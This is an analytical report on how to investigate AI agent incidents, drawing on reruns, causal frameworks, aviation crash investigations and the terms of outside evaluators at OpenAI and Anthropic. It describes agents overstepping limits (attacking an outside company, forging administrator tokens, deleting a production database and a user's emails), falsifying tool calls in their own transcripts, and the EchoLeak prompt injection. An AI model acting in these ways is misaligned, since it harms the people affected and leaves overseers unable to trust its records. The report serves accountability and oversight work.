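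In the payment case, investigators could rerun the agent both with the instruction and with neutral text of the same length in its place. If the agent paid the wrong account in 14 of 20 reruns with the instruction and 1 of 20 with the neutral text, the estimated effect would be 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. The instruction would then be a likely cause, provided the reruns resembled the original closely enough.

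In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes. The incident report attributed the deletion to a database shared by development and the live site. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction, running the project's tests wiped the shared database, and agents checking a bug fix ran those tests in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the live data survived all 15 sessions.

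The team built 108 such replications. Five current models caused harm in 18–33% of the runs with the suspected cause and in at most 1% of those without it. The headline figure, that 89% of the replications reproduced the reported harm, is weaker evidence because it includes successes with older or weaker models and with replications the team revised after they failed. Only 32 replications passed the statistical test with the current models. A replication shows only that a cause can produce the harm, so investigators still need records of the original event to show that it did.

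Wang and colleagues also recreated the beginning of the July message board. They ran 70 agents, 35 of which lacked a key they needed for their task. When a line in the configuration listed a shared board, 11 of those 35 posted requests for their key. When the line listed a read-only copy of a site instead, none of the 70 agents posted. This is good evidence that listing a channel can prompt agents to communicate, but the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so little can be inferred from it about OpenAI's research model.

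Investigators can test a software or configuration fault as an explanation in the same way. Some prompts in the UK AI Security Institute's July evaluation were misconfigured, which might have explained the agents' attacks on outsiders. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that the institute concluded the prompts "do not fully explain the behaviors", because some agents with correct instructions acted the same way.

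### When several causes combine

An investigation that stops at the first confirmed cause will usually miss others that somebody could fix. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, which treat an accident as the end of a chain. They sort causes into three kinds and match each to the information that can test it:

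| Kind of factor | What it covers | Information that helps test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, the harness | System documentation, records of changes, logs from the harness |
| Contextual | How someone defined the task, the tools available, the information the agent received | User prompts, retrieved text, tool versions, permissions and errors |
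| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or carrying out an action | Chain of thought, answers and actions, access to rerun the model |

System and contextual factors make cognitive errors more likely, and the cognitive error is the last step before the harm. The July attack had all three kinds of cause. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and the evaluation ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. The context included impossible tasks and a software service that connected agents to one another and to the internet. The agents then misunderstood how the scorer worked, and many decided to join an attack that they recognised as outside their task.

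Lemieux and Abouzeid report that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the discussion on the message board concerned those tasks. The task design is therefore a plausible contributing cause, but it doesn't excuse the agents' decision.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and reported. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public record includes the hostile email and the lack of effective filtering, but not which cognitive error Copilot made. It may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's request, or recognised them as hostile and complied anyway. These errors could need different fixes, and investigators would need the assistant's logs and chain of thought to tell them apart.

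Developers therefore have to keep more than they publish. Ezell and colleagues would have an incident report name the exact model and system version, the settings that aren't sensitive and the tools involved, with private material removed from any logs. For investigators who ask, developers and the companies running the agents should keep:

- the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with times and identifiers
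- a record of what changed in each model version, including training data, learning methods and the harness
- how the agent obtained access to each tool, what it tried to do, and the tool's state before, during and after
- the means to rerun the same version, under supervision if necessary

They suggest a standard retention period that developers extend when an investigation begins, with longer periods for risky uses such as financial decisions. Under some customers' agreements, the developer normally stores nothing, which may rule out a full investigation. Pustozerova and colleagues add that the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act may run out before anyone notices a slow compromise.

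Pustozerova and colleagues focus on attacks against agents, so they would also document the boundaries between trusted and untrusted components and the messages between agents. They would compare how much autonomy the designers intended with how much the agent had in practice. In their view, an incident can also arise from the way components interact when each worked as expected, and looking for one broken part will then fail.

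A missing safeguard also belongs in the chain of causes. In 21 of the 72 real-world incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, the main cause was unchecked authority: an agent could take a high-impact action that would be limited or require confirmation if a person took it. When their replications required the user to confirm such actions, none of the five models caused harm. If the invented payment agent could change a supplier's account without approval, a finding that "the model" lost the money would leave out the cause that the company could most easily fix. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sensibly treats the failure of existing safeguards as a separate question.

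Groups of agents create a further difficulty. The usual test asks whether the harm would have happened without a given agent. With 700 participants, removing any one of the July agents might have changed nothing, yet it would be absurd to conclude that none of them helped cause the attack. Sardianos and colleagues call it attribution laundering when an act is spread across interchangeable agents in this way. They propose a measure of it:

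`ρ = (effect of removing all agents − sum of the effects of removing each alone) / effect of removing all agents`

Suppose two agents can each send a fraudulent payment, and the second acts only if the first doesn't. Removing either agent alone doesn't prevent the payment, but removing both does, so ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. If the payment instead requires both agents, removing either one prevents it, so ρ = (1 − 2) / 1 = −1. In the first case, investigators can still identify which agent caused the payment by keeping the second inactive, as it actually was, and removing the first. The payment then doesn't happen, so the first agent was a cause.

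A high value of ρ doesn't show that the agents meant to hide behind one another. Engineers often build in spare agents for reliability, and Sardianos and colleagues concede that these produce the same pattern. Nobody has yet calibrated the measure on real incidents.

### Error or intent

Harmful acts often look more deliberate than they are. One personal assistant deleted more than 200 emails after its user had told it only to suggest deletions. According to Wang and colleagues, the assistant had compressed its history to save space and lost the instruction. Investigators need to check what was in the model's context when it acted, because the user's original message and the list of deleted emails would by themselves suggest open disobedience.

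Outsiders are even more likely to mistake an error for an attack. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a hypothetical price-monitoring agent that floods another company's service with requests because its owner configured it badly. The company sees what could be an attack but can't tell whose agent is responsible.

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" for observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind, so the label doesn't settle whether the agent acted intentionally. Investigators can make the narrower, more testable claim that the agent had a particular rule in its context, wrote that an action would break it, and took the action anyway. If they suspect an honest mistake, they can correct the false belief and see whether the behaviour changes. When Järviniemi and colleagues did this with Mythos 5, the attacks continued, so the mistake alone was a poor explanation.

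### Grading and wording the finding

Investigators should grade their confidence about who acted separately from their confidence about why. Lemieux and Abouzeid did this for 16 groups of incidents, most of them from 2026. They had high confidence that an AI agent performed the acts in 13 of the groups, but high confidence about why in only one, a set of academic experiments on pricing.

The break-ins by Anthropic's models during the company's own security tests show why the distinction matters. In July, Anthropic blamed the test setup and how people had run it more than the models' alignment, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that convenient answer. The company thus changed its explanation of why the models broke in, but not its finding that they had done it.

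*AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, reports a primary cause, any secondary causes and a level of confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun base the level of confidence on what each investigator can access. In their hypothetical case of the financial assistant, the provider has the weights and training data and traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The advisory firm reconstructs the rest from its logs with medium confidence, and the regulator, who sees only outputs, has low confidence.

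Access is a poor basis for the highest confidence grade when the provider is also under investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard to reproduce independently. High confidence should require someone without the provider's interests to repeat the test. Sardianos and colleagues separate cause from accountability, which depends on who could have foreseen the harm and who could have intervened.

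The wording should follow the grade. In the payment case, it might develop like this:

| Evidence | What investigators can write |
|---|---|
| A transcript the agent could have written | "The transcript contains an instruction to change the account. We have not established that the agent received it." |
| A gateway copy of the invoice containing the instruction | "The agent received the instruction before it made the payment." |
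| Reruns with and without the instruction | "The instruction probably caused the agent to change the account. It did so in 14 of 20 reruns with the instruction and one of 20 without." |
| Independent records from the invoice's sender and the mail provider | "Someone using this named account sent the invoice containing the instruction." |

Even the last line names the account rather than its owner, because a thief may have used the account. The phrase "consistent with injection" would be a poor substitute for any of these sentences unless investigators also listed the other explanations that fit the evidence.

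Published investigations already contain good examples of restraint. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the July attack "seemed primarily motivated by" an interest in the scorer, and said they didn't know why so many agents stopped early on July 12. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that their results support "the hypothesis" of motivated reasoning. Hugging Face named no developer in its first disclosure, so it had no false accusation to withdraw when OpenAI identified its own models five days later.

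## What aviation and computer-security investigations offer

Air accident investigators have worked under this kind of uncertainty for decades. Unlike people investigating an AI system, they can rely on laws that require aircraft to carry recorders and on international rules that settle who investigates a crash and for what purpose. In 2022 the US government set up a body along similar lines for computer security. All these arrangements have failed at times, and people planning for AI incidents can learn as much from the failures as from the successes.

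### What flight recorders capture

Airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude, heading and the positions of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and other cockpit sounds. According to *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration, investigators can use engine noise, warnings and clicks to work out engine speed, system failures and the timing of events.

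An AI agent's nearest equivalents to flight recordings are its tool calls and chain of thought. The chain of thought deserves the same caution that aviation investigators apply to the spoken record. *Cockpit Voice Recorder Group Chairman's Factual Report* (Brazy, 2000) warns that a cockpit transcript can mislead out of context and that readers should not draw conclusions from it alone.

Manufacturers seal the memory in an armoured case and attach a beacon that signals underwater. The usual industry standard, ED-112, requires the memory to survive an impact of 3,400 g and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C. Both recorders run on the aircraft's electricity, and newer voice recorders also have a backup battery. Circuit breakers can cut the power to a recorder, and in many aircraft they are in the cockpit. The design therefore protects the recording much better from a crash than from the crew.

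### SilkAir 185

On December 19, 1997, a SilkAir Boeing 737 flying from Jakarta to Singapore dived from 35,000 feet into a river in Sumatra, killing all 104 people on board. Both recorders had stopped before the dive. The times below come from the Indonesian National Transportation Safety Committee's *Aircraft Accident Report SilkAir Flight MI 185* (2000):

| Time (UTC) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
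| 09:05:15.6 | Voice recorder stops during normal flight | The recorder itself |
| 09:10:26 | First officer answers a routine radio call | Air traffic control recording |
| 09:11:33.7 | Data recorder stops (estimated) | The recorder's damaged tape |
| 09:12:09 | Aircraft still at 35,000 feet | Radar |
| 09:12:41 | Aircraft at 19,500 feet | Radar |

Only the radar, an out-of-band record, captured any of the dive. It showed the aircraft losing 15,500 feet in at most 32 seconds.

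Investigators worked through the possible reasons the voice recorder had stopped. The recording showed no sign of a fault in the recorder, so the unit had probably lost power. The electrical line that fed it also fed the data recorder, which ran for another six minutes, so that line had not failed. A short circuit or overload would have tripped the circuit breaker with an audible pop. The voice recorder stored enough power to run for another quarter of a second and would have captured the pop, but the recording contained none. The remaining explanations were a broken wire, which makes no sound, or someone pulling the breaker by hand, which makes a sound that tests showed the cockpit noise would have hidden.

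The National Transportation Safety Committee could not say why either recorder had stopped, and concluded that the investigation had "yielded no evidence to explain the cause of the accident".

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part because the aircraft was American-made, looked at the same evidence and disagreed. It considered two unrelated wire breaks, minutes apart and affecting only the recorders, too improbable to take seriously. In simulations, no single mechanical failure reproduced the flight path recorded by radar, but sustained control inputs did. The captain had also pulled a voice recorder's circuit breaker once before, to preserve a conversation. The NTSB concluded that someone had probably flown the aircraft into the dive deliberately, more likely the captain than the first officer.

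The Indonesian committee replied that divers and dredgers had recovered only 73% of the wreckage, that no recorder had captured the control inputs, and that the earlier incident with the breaker had no bearing on the crash. It also rejected the NTSB's account of the captain's finances, because a later audit had found that his assets exceeded his debts.

The Indonesian committee wanted direct evidence for an explanation before accepting it, while the NTSB looked for the explanation that best fitted all the evidence. If a recorder's wire broke on one flight in 100,000, two independent breaks would occur on one flight in ten billion. Deliberate crashes are also extremely rare, but far more common than that. The calculation fails if one event damaged both wires, although the recovered wiring showed no burning or arcing.

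The NTSB had the better argument about the recorders. Its case against the captain in particular was weaker, because it rested partly on disputed evidence about his state of mind, and the NTSB accepted that it could not be certain which pilot had acted. Investigators of an AI incident may well face the same choice when an agent's log stops just before the harm. If they insist on a record of someone stopping the log, they will usually be unable to make a finding against whoever stopped it.

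Readers can also mistake an inconclusive finding for one that rules out a cause. ABC News' *SilkAir Crash Was Probably Intentional* reported that the Indonesian investigators had "ruled out pilot suicide", but the investigators had said only that they could not explain the crash.

### MH370

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on March 8, 2014, on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. *Operational Search for MH370* (2017), a report by the ATSB, the Australian agency that led the underwater search, states that the aircraft's systems stopped automatically reporting its position after the first 38 minutes. Searchers never recovered either flight recorder.

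The aircraft's satellite terminal, however, went on exchanging short automatic messages with a ground station. These "handshakes" kept the connection open and contained no position, but the ground station logged when each reply arrived and at what frequency. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so the delay gave the distance:

`distance = speed of light × delay / 2`

Investigators first subtracted the time the signal spent in the equipment and between the satellite and the ground station. The remaining time gave the distance from the satellite to the aircraft, which placed it somewhere on a large ring on the Earth's surface. An error of one microsecond changes that distance by 150 metres. The signal's frequency helped them choose between parts of the ring, because frequency shifts with the movement of the source, as the pitch of an ambulance siren does. Using the logs and radar together,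 they established that the aircraft had turned back across Malaysia and later flown to the southern Indian Ocean.

Nobody designed these logs to find an aircraft, so the ATSB had to check that the frequency method worked before relying on it. Investigators who adapt billing records or network logs to trace an AI agent should likewise first test their method on runs where they already know what the agent did.

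The logs also showed that the terminal failed to answer the ground station at 18:03:41 UTC and was working again at 18:25:27, according to the ATSB's *MH370 operational search reports*. Somebody on board may have switched the terminal off and on, or its power may have failed and returned, but the ground station could not record the cause.

The ATSB searched more than 120,000 square kilometres of seabed without finding MH370, and the official inquiry could not establish why the aircraft had left its route. Even so, the *Safety Investigation Report* (2018) by the Malaysian ICAO Annex 13 Safety Investigation Team for MH370 contains 19 safety recommendations to aviation authorities in Malaysia and Vietnam, the airline and others. Some failures on the ground were clear even without a known cause. FlightGlobal's *Final inquiry report fails to solve MH370 mystery* describes how controllers in Kuala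 Lumpur relied on the airline for the aircraft's position instead of asking other control centres, and did not alert the air force.

### Alaska Airlines 1282

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The voice recorder worked as designed, but it kept only the latest two hours of sound and continued recording after the landing. By the time maintenance staff cut its power, the oldest surviving sound dated from about 80 minutes after the blowout, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

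The airline's manual told pilots to pull the recorder's circuit breaker after an accident, if possible, but these pilots had just handled an emergency and did not do it. The airline later made dispatchers and maintenance controllers responsible for this too, a sensible change that still depends on someone remembering. A cockpit breaker is also an awkward safeguard because a pilot can use it either to save a recording or to prevent one.

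The NTSB found the cause despite the loss. The flight data survived, and marks on the recovered plug showed that four bolts were missing before it moved. Boeing workers had opened the plug during manufacture and left the bolts out when they closed it. Investigators could not determine why the captain and a flight attendant had been unable to hear each other over the intercom, so they could not tell whether the equipment, the procedures or the training needed to change.

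The more important missing record was a form that Boeing's rules required workers to file whenever they opened a plug. The form would have triggered an inspection after they closed it, but nobody filed one. Investigators never established who had opened the plug, and Boeing told them that its factory security footage no longer existed. Similarly, an AI developer could have complete records of an agent's run but no record of who changed its training or permissions beforehand.

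### The 25-hour rule

The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018, including this one, that suffered because a voice recorder had overwritten its sound. It had asked for 25-hour recorders that same month. Europe has required them on large new aircraft since 2021. The United States followed with a 2024 law and the FAA's rule of February 2, 2026:

| Aircraft | Deadline for a 25-hour voice recorder |
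|---|---|
| New airline aircraft, and other new transport aircraft with 30 or more seats | If built on or after May 16, 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more, with up to 29 seats | If built on or after February 2, 2027 |
| Lighter new aircraft outside airline service that must carry a voice recorder | If built on or after February 2, 2029 |
| Existing aircraft of the kinds in the first row | May 2030, under the 2024 law |

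The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production; Correction Amendment* (2026), published in May, fixed errors of spelling, grammar and formatting.

Cost can't explain the delay, because the FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the price of a new aircraft. Pilots' privacy was a more serious objection, and 37 commenters on the proposal raised it. Some feared that employers or prosecutors would use the recordings, and that crews who expected this would speak less freely. The FAA replied that its own rules forbid it to use the recordings for fines or against a pilot's licence. That answered only part of the objection, because the FAA doesn't control what airlines do with recordings they hold.

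AI developers have a related problem, as Baker and colleagues found when they penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Pilots and models change what they reveal for different reasons, but in both cases, penalising what a record shows can make the record less useful for finding out what happened.

Twenty-five hours would not be enough for AI agents either. A crew normally knows at once that it has had an accident, whereas Anthropic took months to find a break-in by one of its models. Aviation investigators have also lost evidence to late discovery. In 2017 an Air Canada jet lined up to land on a taxiway in San Francisco where other airliners were waiting. Investigators heard about it 46 hours later, and by then the recorder had lost the pilots' conversation.

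### Annex 13

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the rules for investigating international air accidents in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and police can pursue blame and liability separately. The idea is that people will be more candid with investigators who are not trying to punish them.

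Investigators can still say plainly who failed. The NTSB attributed the Alaska 1282 accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and named ineffective enforcement by the FAA as a contributing cause. It did not single out the worker who left out the bolts, partly because nobody would say who it was. A no-blame rule therefore cannot guarantee candour. Some Boeing employees told investigators that they feared reprisals from the company if they spoke up.

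Annex 13 also requires the investigating authority to be independent of the aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere with its work. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured may each appoint an accredited representative, who can examine the evidence and bring advisers. Before publishing, the lead country must send these countries its draft report. It must respond to any objection by amending the report or, if the objecting country wishes, printing that country's comments with it.

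Because of that last rule, anyone can read the SilkAir dispute. The Indonesian report includes the NTSB's dissent in full, with the committee's answers under each point. *Flight International*, a trade magazine, called the report "evasive and worthless", according to FlightGlobal, but the appendix let readers judge the argument. An AI developer that commissions an outside investigation could accept the same obligation at almost no cost.

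The dispute also shows how companies with a stake in the outcome can take part in an investigation. Boeing advised the American representative, who concluded that the aircraft had not failed. SilkAir and a related engineering company advised the representative of Singapore, whose government accepted the finding that no cause could be established. The companies did not choose these conclusions, either of which could have been right, but each company stood to gain from its own side's position. Readers know this only because the report names the advisers.

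### The party system

In the United States, the NTSB brings companies into the investigation itself. Under its party system, it invites organisations whose products, staff or activities were involved in an accident to join as parties, if they can supply technical experts. These usually include the manufacturer, the airline and the unions, and the FAA takes part by right. Lawyers, insurers and people claiming damages may not take part. The experts work in groups under NTSB investigators to establish the facts. NTSB staff then write the analysis without the parties, although each party may submit proposed conclusions.

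Boeing's work on Alaska 1282 is a good example of what a manufacturer can add to an investigation of its own aircraft. Its engineers calculated that either one of the two lower bolts, or the two upper bolts together, would have kept the door plug in place. Outsiders would have struggled to work this out without Boeing's design data. The result also made it harder to blame anything except the factory, so there is little reason to suspect that Boeing slanted it. The NTSB examined the broken parts in its own laboratory, and its investigators tested the undamaged plug on the other side of the aircraft. Even without bolts, that plug didn't move until two people pulled it upward with an estimated force of more than 150 pounds.

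Critics object that the parties can influence an investigation that may cost them a great deal of money. In *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a study by the research organisation RAND, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues pointed out that the companies most likely to be parties are also the most likely defendants in lawsuits over the crash. Even without lying, a company can steer attention toward some explanations, learn early what investigators have found, and prepare its defence, while victims' families have no part in the investigation.

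The NTSB says it relies on the parties because it has only about 400 staff and can't employ an expert on every aircraft. The parties also have opposing interests, so a pilots' union has good reason to challenge a manufacturer that blames the crew. The NTSB can also punish misconduct. After a jet ran off a runway at Jackson Hole in December 2010, American Airlines technicians downloaded the data recorder before handing it over. The NTSB found nothing missing or altered, but expelled the airline from the investigation. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to its findings on Alaska 1282 after the company gave reporters details that were not yet public.

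That defence is convincing where several knowledgeable parties distrust one another, but it would be weaker for an AI incident in which the developer alone understands the model, holds the transcripts and runs the only copy. A party system for AI incidents would therefore need to include the victim, and perhaps engineers from a rival developer. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, would have been a natural opposing party.

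### Storm-0558 and the Cyber Safety Review Board

Computer security had no equivalent of the NTSB until the US Department of Homeland Security created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, under an order from President Biden. Its members were officials and private-sector experts who served part-time. Its most relevant report, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), concerns a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and that the board linked to China. In May and June 2023 the group read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

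The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's servers accepted any access token signed with it, so the hackers could forge a token for someone's mailbox and enter without a password. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw made it work for government and business accounts too. The July agents later forged administrator tokens for OpenAI's software service, which was a similar attack on a smaller scale.

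The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion on June 15. Its analysts had written a rule to flag unusual entries in a log of each time a program opened an email. The department had this log because it paid for a more expensive licence. Customers with the standard licence could not have run the same check. That July, Microsoft agreed to give more customers access to such logs at no extra charge.

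Microsoft's own systems produced the log that exposed the intrusion, so the log was not independent of the company. It helped that someone outside Microsoft could read it and had a reason to look. Companies that use AI agents could detect incidents in the same way if developers gave them detailed logs of what the agents did on their behalf.

The theft of the key remains unexplained. In September 2023 Microsoft said the hackers had probably used an engineer's account to take a file that had been saved when a system crashed and that contained the key. The company acknowledged that it no longer had the logs to prove this. It later told the board that it had found no such file, but did not correct its public account until March 2024, after repeated questions. The board reported that Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses and still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

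Microsoft filled a gap in its logs with a plausible explanation. It hedged the explanation when it published it, but corrected it only months later, under outside pressure. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence and depended on Microsoft's cooperation, but it still called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

The board's membership drew complaints from the start. Some members worked for companies that compete with those under review, so Heather Adkins of Google, the deputy chair, did not take part in the Microsoft review. Recusal deals with an obvious conflict, but it also removes some of the people who know most about the technology. The government officials on the board had conflicts too. ProPublica reported in 2024 that the board had never investigated the SolarWinds hack, the Russian operation that prompted the board's creation, and that an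 inquiry could have exposed failures by the government.

In January 2025, at the start of the second Trump administration, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board's members were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies, and had to leave that work unfinished. The NTSB, by contrast, exists under an act of Congress, so a department can't close it with a memo.

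### How far the comparison with aviation holds

When an aircraft part such as a hydraulic valve fails, it may destroy evidence, but not deliberately. Pilots can tamper with the recorders, which makes SilkAir a closer precedent for the July attack than most crashes. Even there, the suspected interference was limited to switching the recorders off. A pilot has no practical way to make the data recorder show a climb during a dive, whereas some July agents falsified tool calls in their transcripts. Aviation is therefore a better guide to missing records than to false ones. To deal with false records, investigators need tamper-evident logs and recorders outside the agent's control.

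AI investigators can copy a model exactly and rerun it hundreds of times, which is a great advantage over crash investigators, because a crash destroys the aircraft and often kills the crew. The SilkAir investigators used simulators to test how the aircraft would respond to a failure or a control input, but they could not test how its captain would behave on that day. Rerunning an AI model lets investigators test the decision-maker too. The advantage disappears if the developer makes the model inaccessible, as OpenAI did, and shrinks if the model detects that it is being tested.

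Copying also spreads a problem faster. Every copy of a model may share the tendency that caused an incident, much as every aircraft of one type may share a design fault. The day after the Alaska blowout, the FAA issued an emergency order covering other aircraft with the same door plugs. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that two airlines had found problems with their door plugs. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, other developers searched their own records voluntarily.

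Air investigations are also slow. The NTSB took almost 18 months to investigate Alaska 1282, the Indonesian committee took three years on SilkAir, and the Malaysian team took more than four on MH370. Airliners stay in service for decades, so late findings still prevent accidents, but OpenAI released a more capable model within two months of the July attack. Investigators of AI incidents would therefore need to publish the facts within weeks and leave the deeper causes for later, as air investigators do with preliminary reports.

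The biggest difference is legal authority. The NTSB can demand documents, compel testimony and take possession of wreckage, and regulations specify which recorders an aircraft must carry and what they must record. The agency didn't need Boeing's permission to ask about the missing bolts. Wijk and colleagues had no such powers and depended on OpenAI's agreement.

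## Who should investigate, and with what access and powers

An investigation's independence is better judged by who sets the scope, picks the data, pays, controls publication and can compel evidence than by whether outsiders carried it out. An outside team can be independent in some of these respects but not in others. For instance, investigators who take no fee may still see only the records that the developer chose for them.

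### The terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry

Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and joined METR's Wijk and Cotra under contract to METR. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, but invited Wijk and colleagues back twice after they raised questions about the datasets, for a total of six days. The repeat invitations suggest that OpenAI wanted more than a reassuring verdict. But OpenAI was free to refuse further visits, and the team would then have had to publish on the basis of about 285 transcripts.

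OpenAI set the period in scope, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The terms excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-ins into OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation of itself and its planned repairs. The seven questions concerned what the agents did and thought. They didn't cover the conduct of OpenAI's staff and leaders, which a company has more reason to keep out of an investigation than its agents' behavior. The team therefore had no mandate to ask why on-call staff let the June 27 run continue, although that date fell within the period, or why the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about the message board.

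OpenAI also picked the data. It didn't redact the transcripts, but the team had no direct access to the company's infrastructure and couldn't search it for records OpenAI had missed.

METR took no fee, but it received about $400,000 in free credits, which covered its AI analysis. In August, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The credits were worth about half a percent of that, so they are unlikely to have made its report more favourable. METR depends on AI companies much more for access than for money, because it can't study unreleased models without their developers' permission.

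OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The published report opens with a statement that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The team's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased others and marked places where they weren't sure what the original meant. The findings about motive depend heavily on the agents' exact words, and outsiders can't check the paraphrases against the originals.

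Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. The team also changed the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to comments from OpenAI, but writes that it stands by its "substantive claims and conclusions".

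That defence is fairly convincing for the facts the team published. Much of the report is unflattering to OpenAI, and its finding on falsified tool calls is in tension with the company's own assurance. The pressure is more likely to have affected what the team emphasised and left out, which readers can't check. A team that doesn't need the developer's goodwill for its next project would have less reason to soften its report.

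OpenAI also retained CrowdStrike, a computer-security company, as an adviser to its counsel, but this doesn't amount to a second independent investigation. An adviser in that position may investigate thoroughly, but it works for the client. Its findings may also be confidential under the rules that protect legal advice, in which case the client decides who reads them.

### Evaluators working inside the companies

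The METR and Redwood team arrived eight days after OpenAI's public disclosure and had to learn the company's systems while investigating them. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer before anything goes wrong, could start sooner. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, reports in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that leaders of AI companies proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026 as the first step toward controlling the pace of AI development. Apollo warns that such programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions.

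On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It argued that evaluators can see information that is too commercially sensitive or dangerous for it to publish, and then give the public their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

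*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that rules for financial auditors would treat many such ties as conflicts of interest, and also thinks METR has too few staff. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but it can withdraw METR's access at any time, which a bank can't do to its examiners.

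METR has nevertheless published findings that Anthropic would probably not have chosen. In November, METR's review of the company's August risk report said that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. The same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to report this and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they have to rely on METR's interpretation of the missing evidence.

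OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge of employee-level access on September 12. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors for the pilot that followed: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge.

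METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions), including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer's controls and whether anyone would notice. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says this "seems a lot like" contract work.

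Of the three arrangements, Transluce's has the most detailed published terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations by Transluce staff, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides any request for further access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. The table compares these terms with those of the other two arrangements.

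| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, since October | Transluce at OpenAI, from December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days | Ongoing | Six weeks |
| Access | Records that OpenAI supplied | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, evaluations and transcripts |
| Payment | None, but free credits | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Company's control over publication | May redact non-public information | May redact within set categories | May request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
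| Power to compel evidence | None | None | None |

The restriction on internal-only models would seriously weaken an incident investigation. Under Transluce's terms, Wijk and colleagues could have published very little about the July attack, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. The restriction is less harmful in a general review of evaluation methods, but OpenAI shouldn't include it in an agreement on incident investigations.

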